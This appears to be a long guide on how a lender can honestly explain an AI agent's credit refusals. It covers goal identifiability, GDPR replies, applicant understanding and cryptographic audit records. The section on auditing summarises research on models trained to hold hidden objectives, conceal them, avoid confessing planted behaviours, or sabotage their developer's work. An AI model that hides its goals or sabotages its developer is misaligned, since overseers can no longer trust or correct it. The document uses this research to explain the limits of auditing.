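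The stored reward function is enough to support the statement about training. The statement about behaviour needs tests on many applicants, including some for whom a different goal would lead to a different choice. The statement about purpose needs evidence that profit is the agent's learned goal and that this goal produced this refusal. Current methods can hardly ever provide this evidence.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

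Doubling every reward isn't the only change that leaves an agent's choices the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a much less obvious one does so too. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any reward added when the agent enters a state is subtracted one step later. The additions therefore cancel, except for the Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the agent does.

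Suppose an agent can raise the credit limit of a customer who has no debt. Raising it costs the lender 10 euros now, puts her into debt and brings in 50 euros next month, when the account closes. Leaving the limit alone earns 5 euros now and 10 next month. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 100 when she is in debt and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Profit now | Profit next month | Total | Altered reward now | Altered reward next month | Total |
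|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | −10 | 50 | 35 | 80 | −50 | 35 |
| Leave it alone | 5 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The best action is the same under the original and altered rewards. The totals are also the same, unless the customer starts in debt, in which case every total falls by 100 and the ranking stays the same. Yet anyone who read the altered reward would conclude that the lender rewards its agent with 80 euros for putting a customer into debt.

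These two rewards could reasonably be called the same goal, because they agree on the best action however customers behave. Other pairs of rewards agree only until conditions change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about the reward. The best policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. An agent that chooses at random, favouring better actions, reveals more, because its probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another.

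Even exact value estimates don't identify an agent's goal, because many rewards have the same average. Suppose 90% of a group of applicants repay. One reward gives 50 euros for a repaid loan and −300 for a default, which averages 15 euros per approval. Another gives 15 euros for every approval, whether or not the loan is repaid. If refusals earn zero, an agent pursuing either reward approves these applicants and values each approval at 15 euros. If a recession raises defaults to 30%, an approval averages −55 euros under the first reward and still 15 under the second, so an agent pursuing the first would stop lending to this group while an agent pursuing the second would continue.

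Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the environment changes in enough states, evidence from the old environment puts essentially no constraint on the reward in the new one. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after an action, as it does in lending. Their results also assume a finite, fully observable environment and unlimited data, so a real observer usually knows even less.

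They suggest combining evidence from several environments, which a lender with a simulator can do. Running the agent at both default rates would distinguish the two rewards in the example. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that such experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent is a perfect maximiser, generalises perfectly and observes everything relevant. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

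### Goals and mistakes

If the agent isn't a perfect maximiser, an odd choice may come from an odd goal or from bad reasoning towards an ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The refusals of a credit agent are compatible with:

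- a goal of making profit and a planner that picks the best action
- a goal of losing money and a planner that always picks the worst action
- no goal at all and a planner that follows a fixed rule

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help identify an agent's goal if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, and assuming the agent has no goal makes it about as short as possible. The result assumes a programming language in which such reversals are easy to write. They also claim that the account people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, but their arguments for this are informal.

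People often agree when they judge each other's motives because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how well others reason. Those assumptions don't come from observation alone. This explanation comes from work on machines that infer human preferences.

A lender can examine the agent's code as well as its behaviour. Advanzia's program picks the action with the highest estimate, so the bank can rule out a planner that picks the worst. It is harder to tell whether an estimate is mistaken or reflects a different goal. The invented agent adds 2 euros for each month at an address. Those 2 euros could reflect something it has learned, rightly or wrongly, about people who move often defaulting more, or a preference for settled customers whether or not they are profitable. The uncertainty is greater with language models because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception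 Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, researchers are often unsure of both the model's goals and its beliefs.

### Why the reward record doesn't settle it

The lender's record of its reward function, made before training, is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of the goal the agent learned. The standard example of an agent learning a different goal is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

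This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. It is a different problem from a badly written reward function. The CoinRun reward was correct, but an accurate record of it would still have misled anyone who used it to predict the agent's behaviour.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same best policies in every training situation. An agent trained that way may learn either goal. More varied training reduces the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

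Langosco and colleagues also compared their agent's actions with its estimates of future reward. Separate parts of the agent produced the two. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. A lender whose agent has separate parts like these shouldn't quote the estimates as the reason for an action. Advanzia's agents choose actions directly from their estimates, so the two can't diverge in this way.

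A goal can also survive from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to find one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. Each agent then chose between two objects, in 276 combinations. The choices were far from random, and a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences significantly. If a lender makes version 3 by training version 2 further, it should therefore keep the reward functions of both.

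Tests of language models provide similar evidence. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test of DeepMind's Gopher, which had learned to ask for missing values before working out a sum. It still asked redundant questions when no values were missing. Arghal and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a maze. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The instructions stated the goal clearly but didn't fully determine what the agent pursued.

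A supplier's published principles are evidence of what it intended to teach a model, but much weaker evidence of what the model learned. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained models on documents about a written charter, many of which showed models following it. When they replaced these demonstrations with the same amount of general description for some clauses, the training had less effect on behaviour under those clauses in both models tested.

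### An agent that prefers customers in debt

A credit agent could make the same kind of mistake with debt. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had become something like a goal in itself, perhaps because the agent came across keys more often than rewards.

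Debt can have the same role as the keys. Suppose a customer who owes 1,000 euros pays 15 euros of interest a month and has a 0.5% monthly chance of default, and a default would cost the lender 800 euros. On average, the lender earns about 11 euros a month from her, compared with 3 euros in shop fees from a customer who clears her balance. If nearly all the indebted customers in the simulator are like her, an agent that learns "keep customers in debt" scores as well as one that learns "make profit". Debt is also the easier goal to learn, because the agent sees balances every month but defaults only occasionally.

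When the monthly chance of default rises to 2.5%, the lender loses about 5 euros a month on the indebted customer. An agent that had learned to pursue profit would then stop raising limits for such customers, while one that had learned to pursue debt would continue. Before the rise, both would make the same decisions and leave the same decision logs.

The refused applicant's −20 is ambiguous in the same way. It could be an estimate of profit. It could also be low because the agent learned that people who have just moved tend to pay off their balances and leave.

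The lender must also check whether its own reward explains the preference. At Advanzia, expected revenue rises with the balance, so the reward formula favours debt as long as the risk is low. An agent that raises limits for profitable borrowers is doing what its developers rewarded, and the lender can't blame a training accident. The preference is misgeneralisation only if the agent still favours debt where debt loses money.

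*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested trained agents in situations where the intended goal and a suspected substitute led to different actions, and scored them on both goals. The lender can use the same method to check whether its agent pursues profit or debt. It could simulate 1,000 pairs of customers, each with one who is in debt and loses the lender money and one who clears her balance and is profitable. If the agent gives the profitable customer the larger increase in 940 pairs, the lender has good evidence that the agent isn't pursuing debt. If it does so in only 310, the lender shouldn't tell anyone that the agent behaves as if it maximises profit, and should add more such customers to the simulator and retrain the agent.

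The test covers only the substitute goal the lender thought of. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their CoinRun experiments, where the results fitted both "run to the right" and "run to the wall" until the researchers built a permeable wall.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

An auditor who inspects the model itself might find a goal that nobody thought to test for. In 2025 Anthropic tried this with a language model to which its researchers had given a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs in training. The model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). One was that they rate recipes more highly when the ingredients include chocolate. Further training taught the model to conceal its objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model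 Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams that didn't know the objective identified it, partly by inspecting which features were active inside the model.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on examining the internals and searching the training data, and a lender that can only send prompts to a supplier's model can do neither.

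An audit like this lets a developer claim only that a known objective can be detected, because the researchers had planted the objective and could check the auditors' answers against it. A lender has no planted objective to check against. If its auditors find no other goal, it can say only that people with a certain kind of access looked for a certain time without finding one.

The 2026 audits give some idea of how reliable such a statement is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It was right 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete. A developer that used this method and found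 nothing would have to add that the method missed about two in five planted behaviours in this test.

Audits are better at detecting overt goals than hidden ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an automated auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others. The result would support a statement that a model isn't overtly pursuing one particular goal, provided a person had read the most suspicious cases.

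Comparing a model with other models can reveal more about its goal. *Diff Mining* compares a model's word probabilities before and after further training, and in Anthropic's test model this brought up telltale words such as "chocolate". A lender that trains a supplier's model further should therefore keep the original. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes searching for planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, by comparing a model's internal activity with that of reference models. The planted objective ranked first in all six runs, but the researchers ranked the results using prompts chosen to bring out each objective. A real auditor doesn't know the objective in advance and has no examples of it, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

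These success rates may not hold for goals that nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still found quirks much more easily with some training methods than with others, and the most realistic method often made them harder to find.

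In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a credit decision. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of data, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. An AI system saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each field improved the accuracy of these predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the other tools gave no reliable benefit. Even if such tools worked well, a lender could use them only to say which facts the agent used, not what it used them for.

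The statement "It refused you in order to protect our profit" makes a causal claim. The most directly relevant result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviour that arose by itself and asked an AI system to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change it. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help with these predictions, although all three had worked on planted goals. One of the tools describes that activity in ordinary sentences. When an edit did change the behaviour, this tool's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. They usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them.

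A small network is much easier to examine. Advanzia's agents have five inputs, so testing every combination of 20 values per input would take 3.2 million runs, which a computer can finish quickly. The bank would then have a nearly complete picture of what the agent does, but many goals would still fit that behaviour.

### Wording that stays within the evidence

A goal that predicts an agent's decisions well supports a statement about its behaviour, but does not establish why it made a particular decision. Arghal and colleagues describe a long tradition in philosophy and economics that values goals for their power to explain and predict behaviour. On that view, if "it maximises profit" predicts the agent's decisions well, profit is its goal and no further proof is needed. But a goal that predicts 96% of decisions may still be wrong about the applicant's, and "in order to" refers to the decision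 in her case.

The lender can choose its wording according to what it has. The test results below are invented.

| Wording | Evidence the lender needs |
|---|---|
| "We trained the system to maximise our profit over 36 months." | The stored reward function, and those of any earlier versions it was built on |
| "In tests on 10,000 simulated applicants, 96% of its decisions were the more profitable choice." | The test results and a description of the simulator |
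| "Where profit and customer debt pointed to different choices, it chose profit in 94% of tests." | Tests designed to separate the two goals |
| "It estimated that approving your application would lose us 20 euros." | The decision log, a successful replay, and a check that its estimates match simulated profit |
| "It refused you in order to protect our profit." | Proof of the learned goal and its role in this decision, which no current method reliably provides |

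The wording about the estimate is usually the most useful to the applicant, but the lender should say "lose" only if the agent's values match the losses in the simulator. If the lender loses about 20 euros each in the simulator on applicants whom the agent values at around −20 euros, it can fairly describe the number as an estimate of profit. Otherwise, it should call the number a score.

A lender that uses a language-model agent can quote the instructions it gave the agent, for example "We instructed the system to approve applicants who can afford the credit". The lender should attribute any statement about training to the supplier. Neither the instructions nor the statement about training justifies a claim about what the model wanted, even in softer phrases such as "the system was concerned that".

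For the applicant refused on 3 December 2026, the lender could write: "We trained the system to maximise our long-run profit. It estimated that approving your application would lose us 20 euros, and it refuses any application with an estimated profit of zero or less." She can then dispute the estimate or object to a lender choosing its customers by profit, and neither argument depends on the agent's actual goal.

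## Answering the person who asks

On 7 December 2026 the refused applicant emails the lender: "Why did you turn me down?" She doesn't have to mention the GDPR, and doesn't. Under Article 12, the lender has a month from receiving her request, so it must answer by 7 January 2027. If the request is complex, the lender can take two more months, but it must tell her so, and why, by 7 January. The answer must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", in clear and plain language.

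### From request to reply

The lender's staff first work out which decision she means. That is easy for someone the agent has refused once, but harder for a customer whose limit it adjusts every month. The staff then suspend deletion of her log entry and policy version 3. If they have real doubts about who sent the email, they ask for proof of identity, because the answer will contain financial data.

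Before analysing anything, the lender should send her the three facts the agent used and ask whether they are right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if the bank happened to tell her that it would have approved her with a lower ratio, one she already has. Showing her the record is easier and more reliable.

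An employee then replays the decision, drafts the explanation and tests each claim by running version 3 on altered files. A colleague who neither built the agent nor drafted the explanation checks each sentence against the record that supports it and deletes any sentence without one. After sending the letter, the lender files it with the log entry, the replay, the altered files and the reviewer's name, so that staff can see what they said and why if the person who asked writes again in a year.

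### A reply to the refused applicant

The first column of the table, read from top to bottom, is the whole letter. The other two columns are for the lender's file.

| Letter | Record behind it | Legal element |
|---|---|---|
| You asked why we refused your application on 3 December 2026. | Decision log: number and time | The decision in question |
| Our computer system refused it, and no member of staff was involved. | Decision log: no human action | Role of software and staff |
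| It used your monthly income of 2,100 euros (from your payslip), one missed payment (from the credit agency) and your 10 months at your address (from your form). | Decision log: inputs and sources | Her personal data |
| It considered nothing else, such as savings. | List of inputs for version 3 | The procedure |
| If any of this is wrong, tell us and we will correct it and decide again. | Correction procedure | Right to correct data (GDPR, Article 16) |
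| We trained the system to maximise our long-run profit. | Stored reward function | Arguably a principle applied |
| It refuses any application with an estimated profit of zero or less, and it estimated that yours would lose us 20 euros. | Logged scores and threshold; replay; check against simulated profit | The procedure and the result |
| Income and time at an address count for you, and missed payments against you. | Tests of version 3 on altered files | The criteria |
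| No missed payment, an income above 2,500 euros, or more than 20 months at your address would each have led to approval if nothing else had changed. | Runs of version 3 with one input altered | The reasons, and data that would have changed the result |
| We may change the system, so we can't promise that a later application will succeed. | Changelog | Limits of the explanation |
| The refusal means that we will not open an account for you; we have not told other lenders. | Account records and outgoing messages | Significance and consequences |
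| You can contest the refusal, send us your views and ask a member of staff to decide again. | Review procedure | GDPR, Article 22(3) |
| You can also complain to the data-protection authority or go to court. | Authority's contact details | GDPR, Articles 15 and 79 |

### Two replies to avoid

A poor reply would be "Your profile did not meet our criteria," which is true of everyone the lender refuses. It includes no fact the applicant could check and no criterion she could dispute, and it leaves out that software made the decision.

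General information about how a system works doesn't explain a particular decision to the person who asks. In May 2023 the Berlin data-protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had automatically refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. When he asked why, it described its scoring procedure but not his case, so he couldn't tell which facts had counted against him, according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

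The reply "We refused your application mainly because of your income" would mislead the applicant. The lender could defend it with a calculation that compares her with a typical approved applicant, since income does account for the largest share in that comparison. But she might spend a year looking for better-paid work and never check the missed payment, although correcting that entry, if it is wrong, would be enough for approval. Huang and Grote call it "explanation hacking" when a company chooses, from several true explanations, the one that suits it. They consider even an honest primary reason too limited for someone who wants to contest a decision.

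### What readers understand

Even specialist lawyers struggle with the raw output of explanation methods. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked GDPR experts to advise an imaginary bank that had automatically refused a customer credit (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025). They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. Each expert saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most across all customers, along with two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart of what each input contributed, a table of altered applications that the model would have approved, or a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval.

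The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They thought the overall chart was inadequate for contesting the decision because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. They were divided on the SHAP chart and the rules. A small majority thought the counterfactuals were suitable for contesting the refusal but not for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert thought they would make a customer happy but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. Only six experts rated the counterfactuals, so a small majority is weak evidence, and lawyers may misjudge what bank customers understand. Even so, the experts sensibly advised explaining charts in plain text and starting with a short answer that leads to more detail for those who want it.

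In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, and paid them for correctly judging whether to accept or challenge each one. Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows the share who challenged each wrong decision and the share who felt confident that they could challenge one.

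| Explanation | Wrong data | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant fact ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with sources and averages | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the inputs used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Inputs used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

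People who learned nothing about the algorithm's logic were the best at spotting flaws in it and the least confident. All four groups accepted the two correct decisions about equally often, so these people weren't simply challenging everything. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The setting was also artificial. A decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own simplified prediction of missed payments, and real lenders consider more than that.

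The GDPR requires a European lender to explain the logic, so the lender can't leave it out. It can put the data first and say which information the agent didn't use, which is why the letter mentions savings. It should also test draft letters on customers by planting errors and counting how many people find them. In this experiment, asking people whether they liked the letter would have favoured the wrong explanations.

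Counterfactuals may be harder to follow than they seem. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), they appeared to lower people's understanding of a loan-decision interface. Twelve participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, while six described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. These are only written comments, but they are a reason to put counterfactuals into one plain sentence rather than a table of hypothetical applicants.

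### Grounds for overturning a decision

An applicant can fully understand a refusal and still have no grounds to overturn it. Suppose the explanation shows that the agent refuses at an income of 2,500 euros and approves at 2,501. If two such similar people ought to get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that such a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition shows only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

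They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is proof that the data was wrong, if the correct data would change the result. Another is relevant evidence that the model didn't consider, such as a letter in which the applicant's bank confirms that it caused the missed payment. The agent has no input for such a letter, so a person has to weigh it.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. The lender trained five versions of its agent with different random seeds. If two would approve her and three would refuse her, at least two of the five are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A tiny lead in simulated profit may explain why the lender released run 4, but it would be a poor reason to trust that run over the others. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be told about such disagreement. The lender already has the other four policies and can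 run them in seconds to find these cases, which it should at least send to a member of staff.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This doesn't show that access caused the success. One researcher coded every case, and a case counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which stronger cases are more likely to contain. Stewart also attributes the gap largely to which disputes reach the courts.

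The more useful proposal, which Stewart and Huang and Grote share, is to let people test their own questions on the system. The lender could let the applicant run the system on five altered versions of her file, with an employee to help her choose them. She might ask what would have happened if her income had included 450 euros of regular overtime. The agent would have valued that application at +2.50 and approved it, so she would know that her overtime payslips are worth sending. Limiting the number of runs makes it harder for outsiders to copy the model or extract other people's data.

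### When replay gives a different decision

If the replay approves her, the lender can't use it to explain the refusal. Staff should first check whether the replay used a newer credit report or today's date. If the fault was in the original run, for example because software had filled in missing data, that fault is the explanation and she should get a corrected decision. If they can't find the cause, they should tell her so, offer a fresh human decision, and replay other decisions from the same day to see who else was affected.

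It is normal for a language-model agent's decisions to vary somewhat when it runs on the same application repeatedly. The lender can tell an applicant that the system refused her application in 46 of 50 repeat runs. If it refused her in only 27, the original refusal may well have been due to chance, and a person should decide the application afresh.

### When the explanation exposes a fault

Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name as the applicant. With the correct data, the agent values her application at +20, so the lender should approve it and report the error to the credit agency. The lender would find it hard to refuse her again without questioning the agent it relies on for every other applicant.

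A lender that discovers an unlawful factor in a decision should tell the applicant about it as well as decide again. Suppose a language-model agent approves a loan applicant's file in 4 of 50 runs, but in 30 of 50 once staff replace her foreign-sounding name with a local one. A letter that gave only a missed payment as the reason for refusal could be accurate and still conceal discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that such a result should entitle her to contest the refusal even if smaller changes to her file would also have reversed it. The lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied, even if its lawyers worry that telling her about the effect of her name will help her sue. Leaving that out would breach this duty as well.

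The lender should therefore tell her, have a person decide without seeing the agent's output, and stop the agent from refusing anyone until staff have found and removed the cause. The lender also needs to look for other people the agent treated in the same way. Testing one characteristic at a time may miss some of them, because an agent could, for example, disadvantage only foreign women.

### When several explanations are true

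The letter can include all three of the applicant's counterfactuals because they fit in one sentence. A language-model agent that reads a year of bank statements might produce dozens. In that case, the lender should first list facts that could be wrong or unlawful to use, since these help her contest the decision, and then changes she could make before applying again. The two groups overlap little, as Huang and Grote point out, because people can't easily change their age or ethnicity. The lender should decide on this order before any complaint arrives, and offer the full list to anyone who asks.

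### When no explanation holds up

Sometimes the log is incomplete, the supplier has withdrawn the model, or every proposed reason fails its test. The lender should then begin its letter to the applicant honestly: "We can't establish why our system refused your application." The letter should still give the applicant the data the lender holds and say that software made the decision.

The lender should also offer a fresh decision by an employee who has the authority to approve the application and can consider new evidence. She shouldn't see the agent's score before deciding, because it could influence her. She gives reasons for her decision, but they don't explain the original refusal, and the applicant can still complain about that.

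One unexplained refusal may be an accident, but if several have the same cause, the lender can't meet its duty to the next applicant either and has to change how it uses the agent. It could return to an earlier version whose decisions it can explain, or replace the agent with a readable scorecard. It could also let the agent approve applications but send every likely refusal to staff. This works only if staff make the decisions themselves, and at 20 minutes each, 1,000 cases a month would take about two full-time employees. If the lender won't pay for that and has no policy it can explain, it should withdraw the agent from credit decisions.

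## Which explanation claims a regulator can check later

Suppose the refused applicant doesn't believe the lender's letter and complains to the data-protection authority, and an official opens the file in March 2028. By then the lender has replaced version 3 of its agent, and the employee who drafted the letter has left. The official can still check the claims about what a stored policy does with stored data, which make up most of the letter. Claims are harder to check if they concern what an employee did, why the agent did something, or everything the agent might ever do.

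| Claim | Evidence | Test | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We used these data" | Decision log; the credit agency's own records | Replay, then compare with the outside records | Minutes to hours per case | Checkable by replay, except for errors at the source |
| "Version 3 decided" | Stored policy with a dated fingerprint | Match the fingerprint, then replay | Minutes | Checkable by replay |
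| "Different data would have changed the result" | Stored policy and inputs | Run the altered file | One run for a small network, about 100 for a language model | Checkable by replay |
| "A person reviewed it" | Access records; how often staff overturn decisions | Interviews; files with planted errors | Days | Presence checkable, quality only partly |
| "We never use this factor" | List of inputs; stored policy | Change the factor in many files; formal proof for small networks | Hours to weeks | Partly checkable |
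| "We trained it on this objective and these data" | Dated training files | Repeat the training, or prove each step | Low for a small network, usually prohibitive for a large model | Partly checkable |
| "It refused you in order to protect our profit" | None that would be enough | None | Unknown | Not checkable at present |

### Fixing the files in time

A replay in 2028 proves little if the lender could have swapped the policy after the complaint. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that anyone with access to an ordinary log can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. The paper recommends cryptographic commitments, which it compares to a sealed document in safe keeping. A program turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, and changing one digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The lender publishes the fingerprint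 on a known date and keeps the file. If it later hands over the file, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

Someone other than the lender has to supply the date. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the fingerprint in a newspaper or an official gazette. In the EU, the lender can also send the fingerprint to a qualified timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. Under the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic signatures, courts presume that such a timestamp is accurate and that the data have not changed since.

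A fingerprint of a log entry would not by itself keep the entry secret. The agent uses three facts, so somebody could try every combination of a whole-euro income up to 10,000, up to 9 missed payments and a stay of up to 499 months. A computer can work through these roughly 50 million combinations quickly until one produces the same fingerprint. The lender should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and store that number with the entry.

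The lender can timestamp a whole day's decisions at once. Software combines the day's fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains, which the timestamping service signs. With 1,024 decisions in a day, the lender needs only ten other fingerprints to prove that a particular entry was included.

A commitment proves that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. If the lender's software recorded somebody else's missed payment, the fingerprint will still match the file. A commitment also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because the lender could leave an application out. Numbering the entries consecutively makes gaps visible, and if each refusal letter includes the entry's number and fingerprint, applicants hold evidence that the lender can't withdraw.

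Kroll and colleagues also point out that a company can publish a meaningless fingerprint, or destroy the file and claim to have lost it. An observer can then tell that something is wrong but not what the file contained. They suggest that an oversight body could punish the company and assume that the missing file would have counted against it, much as American courts may when a party to a lawsuit deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

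A lender could also commit to too many files. If the invented lender deposited fingerprints of all five policies it trained without saying which was in service, it could later produce whichever policy best fitted its letter. It therefore needs to deposit each fingerprint with a label giving the version and start date.

Refusals decided by chance need extra protection because a lender that dislikes a draw can draw again. Kroll and colleagues describe a way to prevent this. The lender commits to a secret random value well before applications arrive, and the applicant enters a short number of her own on the form. Software calculates the draw from these two values and an identifier that the lender can't easily change. Neither side can choose the outcome, and an official can repeat the calculation years later.

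### Replay audits

With the policy and the log entry fixed, the official can check the applicant's letter quickly. She matches both fingerprints and runs version 3 on the logged inputs, which should produce −20. She then removes the missed payment, which should produce an approval. These tests check the letter's claims about the policy version and about what different data would have produced. If the lender had secretly used a fourth input, a replay on the three logged ones would probably not produce −20. A replay can't test the data themselves, so she also needs the credit agency's record of what it sent at 10:41 that morning.

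One correct letter is weak evidence about the lender's other letters. To judge those, the authority can draw a random sample and test each letter in the same way. If a share *p* of all explanations is false, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of finding one, the authority therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of explanations are false, that comes to 299 checks.

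| Share of false explanations | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many letters the lender has sent, unless it has sent few. With only 1,000 letters, ten of them false, about 260 checks are enough. Even if all 299 checks succeed, a lender that sent 40,000 letters may have given nearly 400 people a false explanation.

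The formula holds only if every false explanation in the sample fails its test. If the tests catch only 80% of them, the detectable share falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the authority needs 373 checks. The sample must also be honest, so the authority should first fix the list of letters, then compare it with the timestamped log, and only then draw the sample itself. False explanations may be concentrated in one group, such as applicants with foreign names. Detecting a 1% error rate in that group takes 299 checks within it, however many letters the authority has tested elsewhere.

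For a small network, software can do nearly all of this. Checking a language-model agent takes more work because its answers vary between runs. If each check runs the original file 50 times and one altered file 50 times, 299 checks take 29,900 runs. At an assumed 2 cents per run, that costs about 600 euros, which is cheap for an investigation.

### Whether a person reviewed the decision

Replaying a decision can't establish that a loan officer studied the file. If the lender timestamped its access records when they were created, it can't have invented them after the complaint, but the records don't show whether she thought about the case.

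Investigators can test the quality of review by planting files with serious faults in an officer's queue. If an attentive officer would notice such a fault half the time, she would miss all five of five planted faults only about 3% of the time, so missing all five is good evidence that an officer isn't really reviewing. But a test in 2028 shows the officer's habits in 2028, and the disputed decision dates from 2026. The best evidence for that period is the share of recommendations she overturned, together with her own account. Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about this kind of fact.

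### That a factor is never used

"We never use nationality" can mean several things, some easier to check than others. The lender may mean that the agent never receives nationality as an input, which an official can confirm from the list of inputs and the committed program. Leaving nationality out is a real but limited safeguard, because the agent may still infer it from another input, such as a short time at an address.

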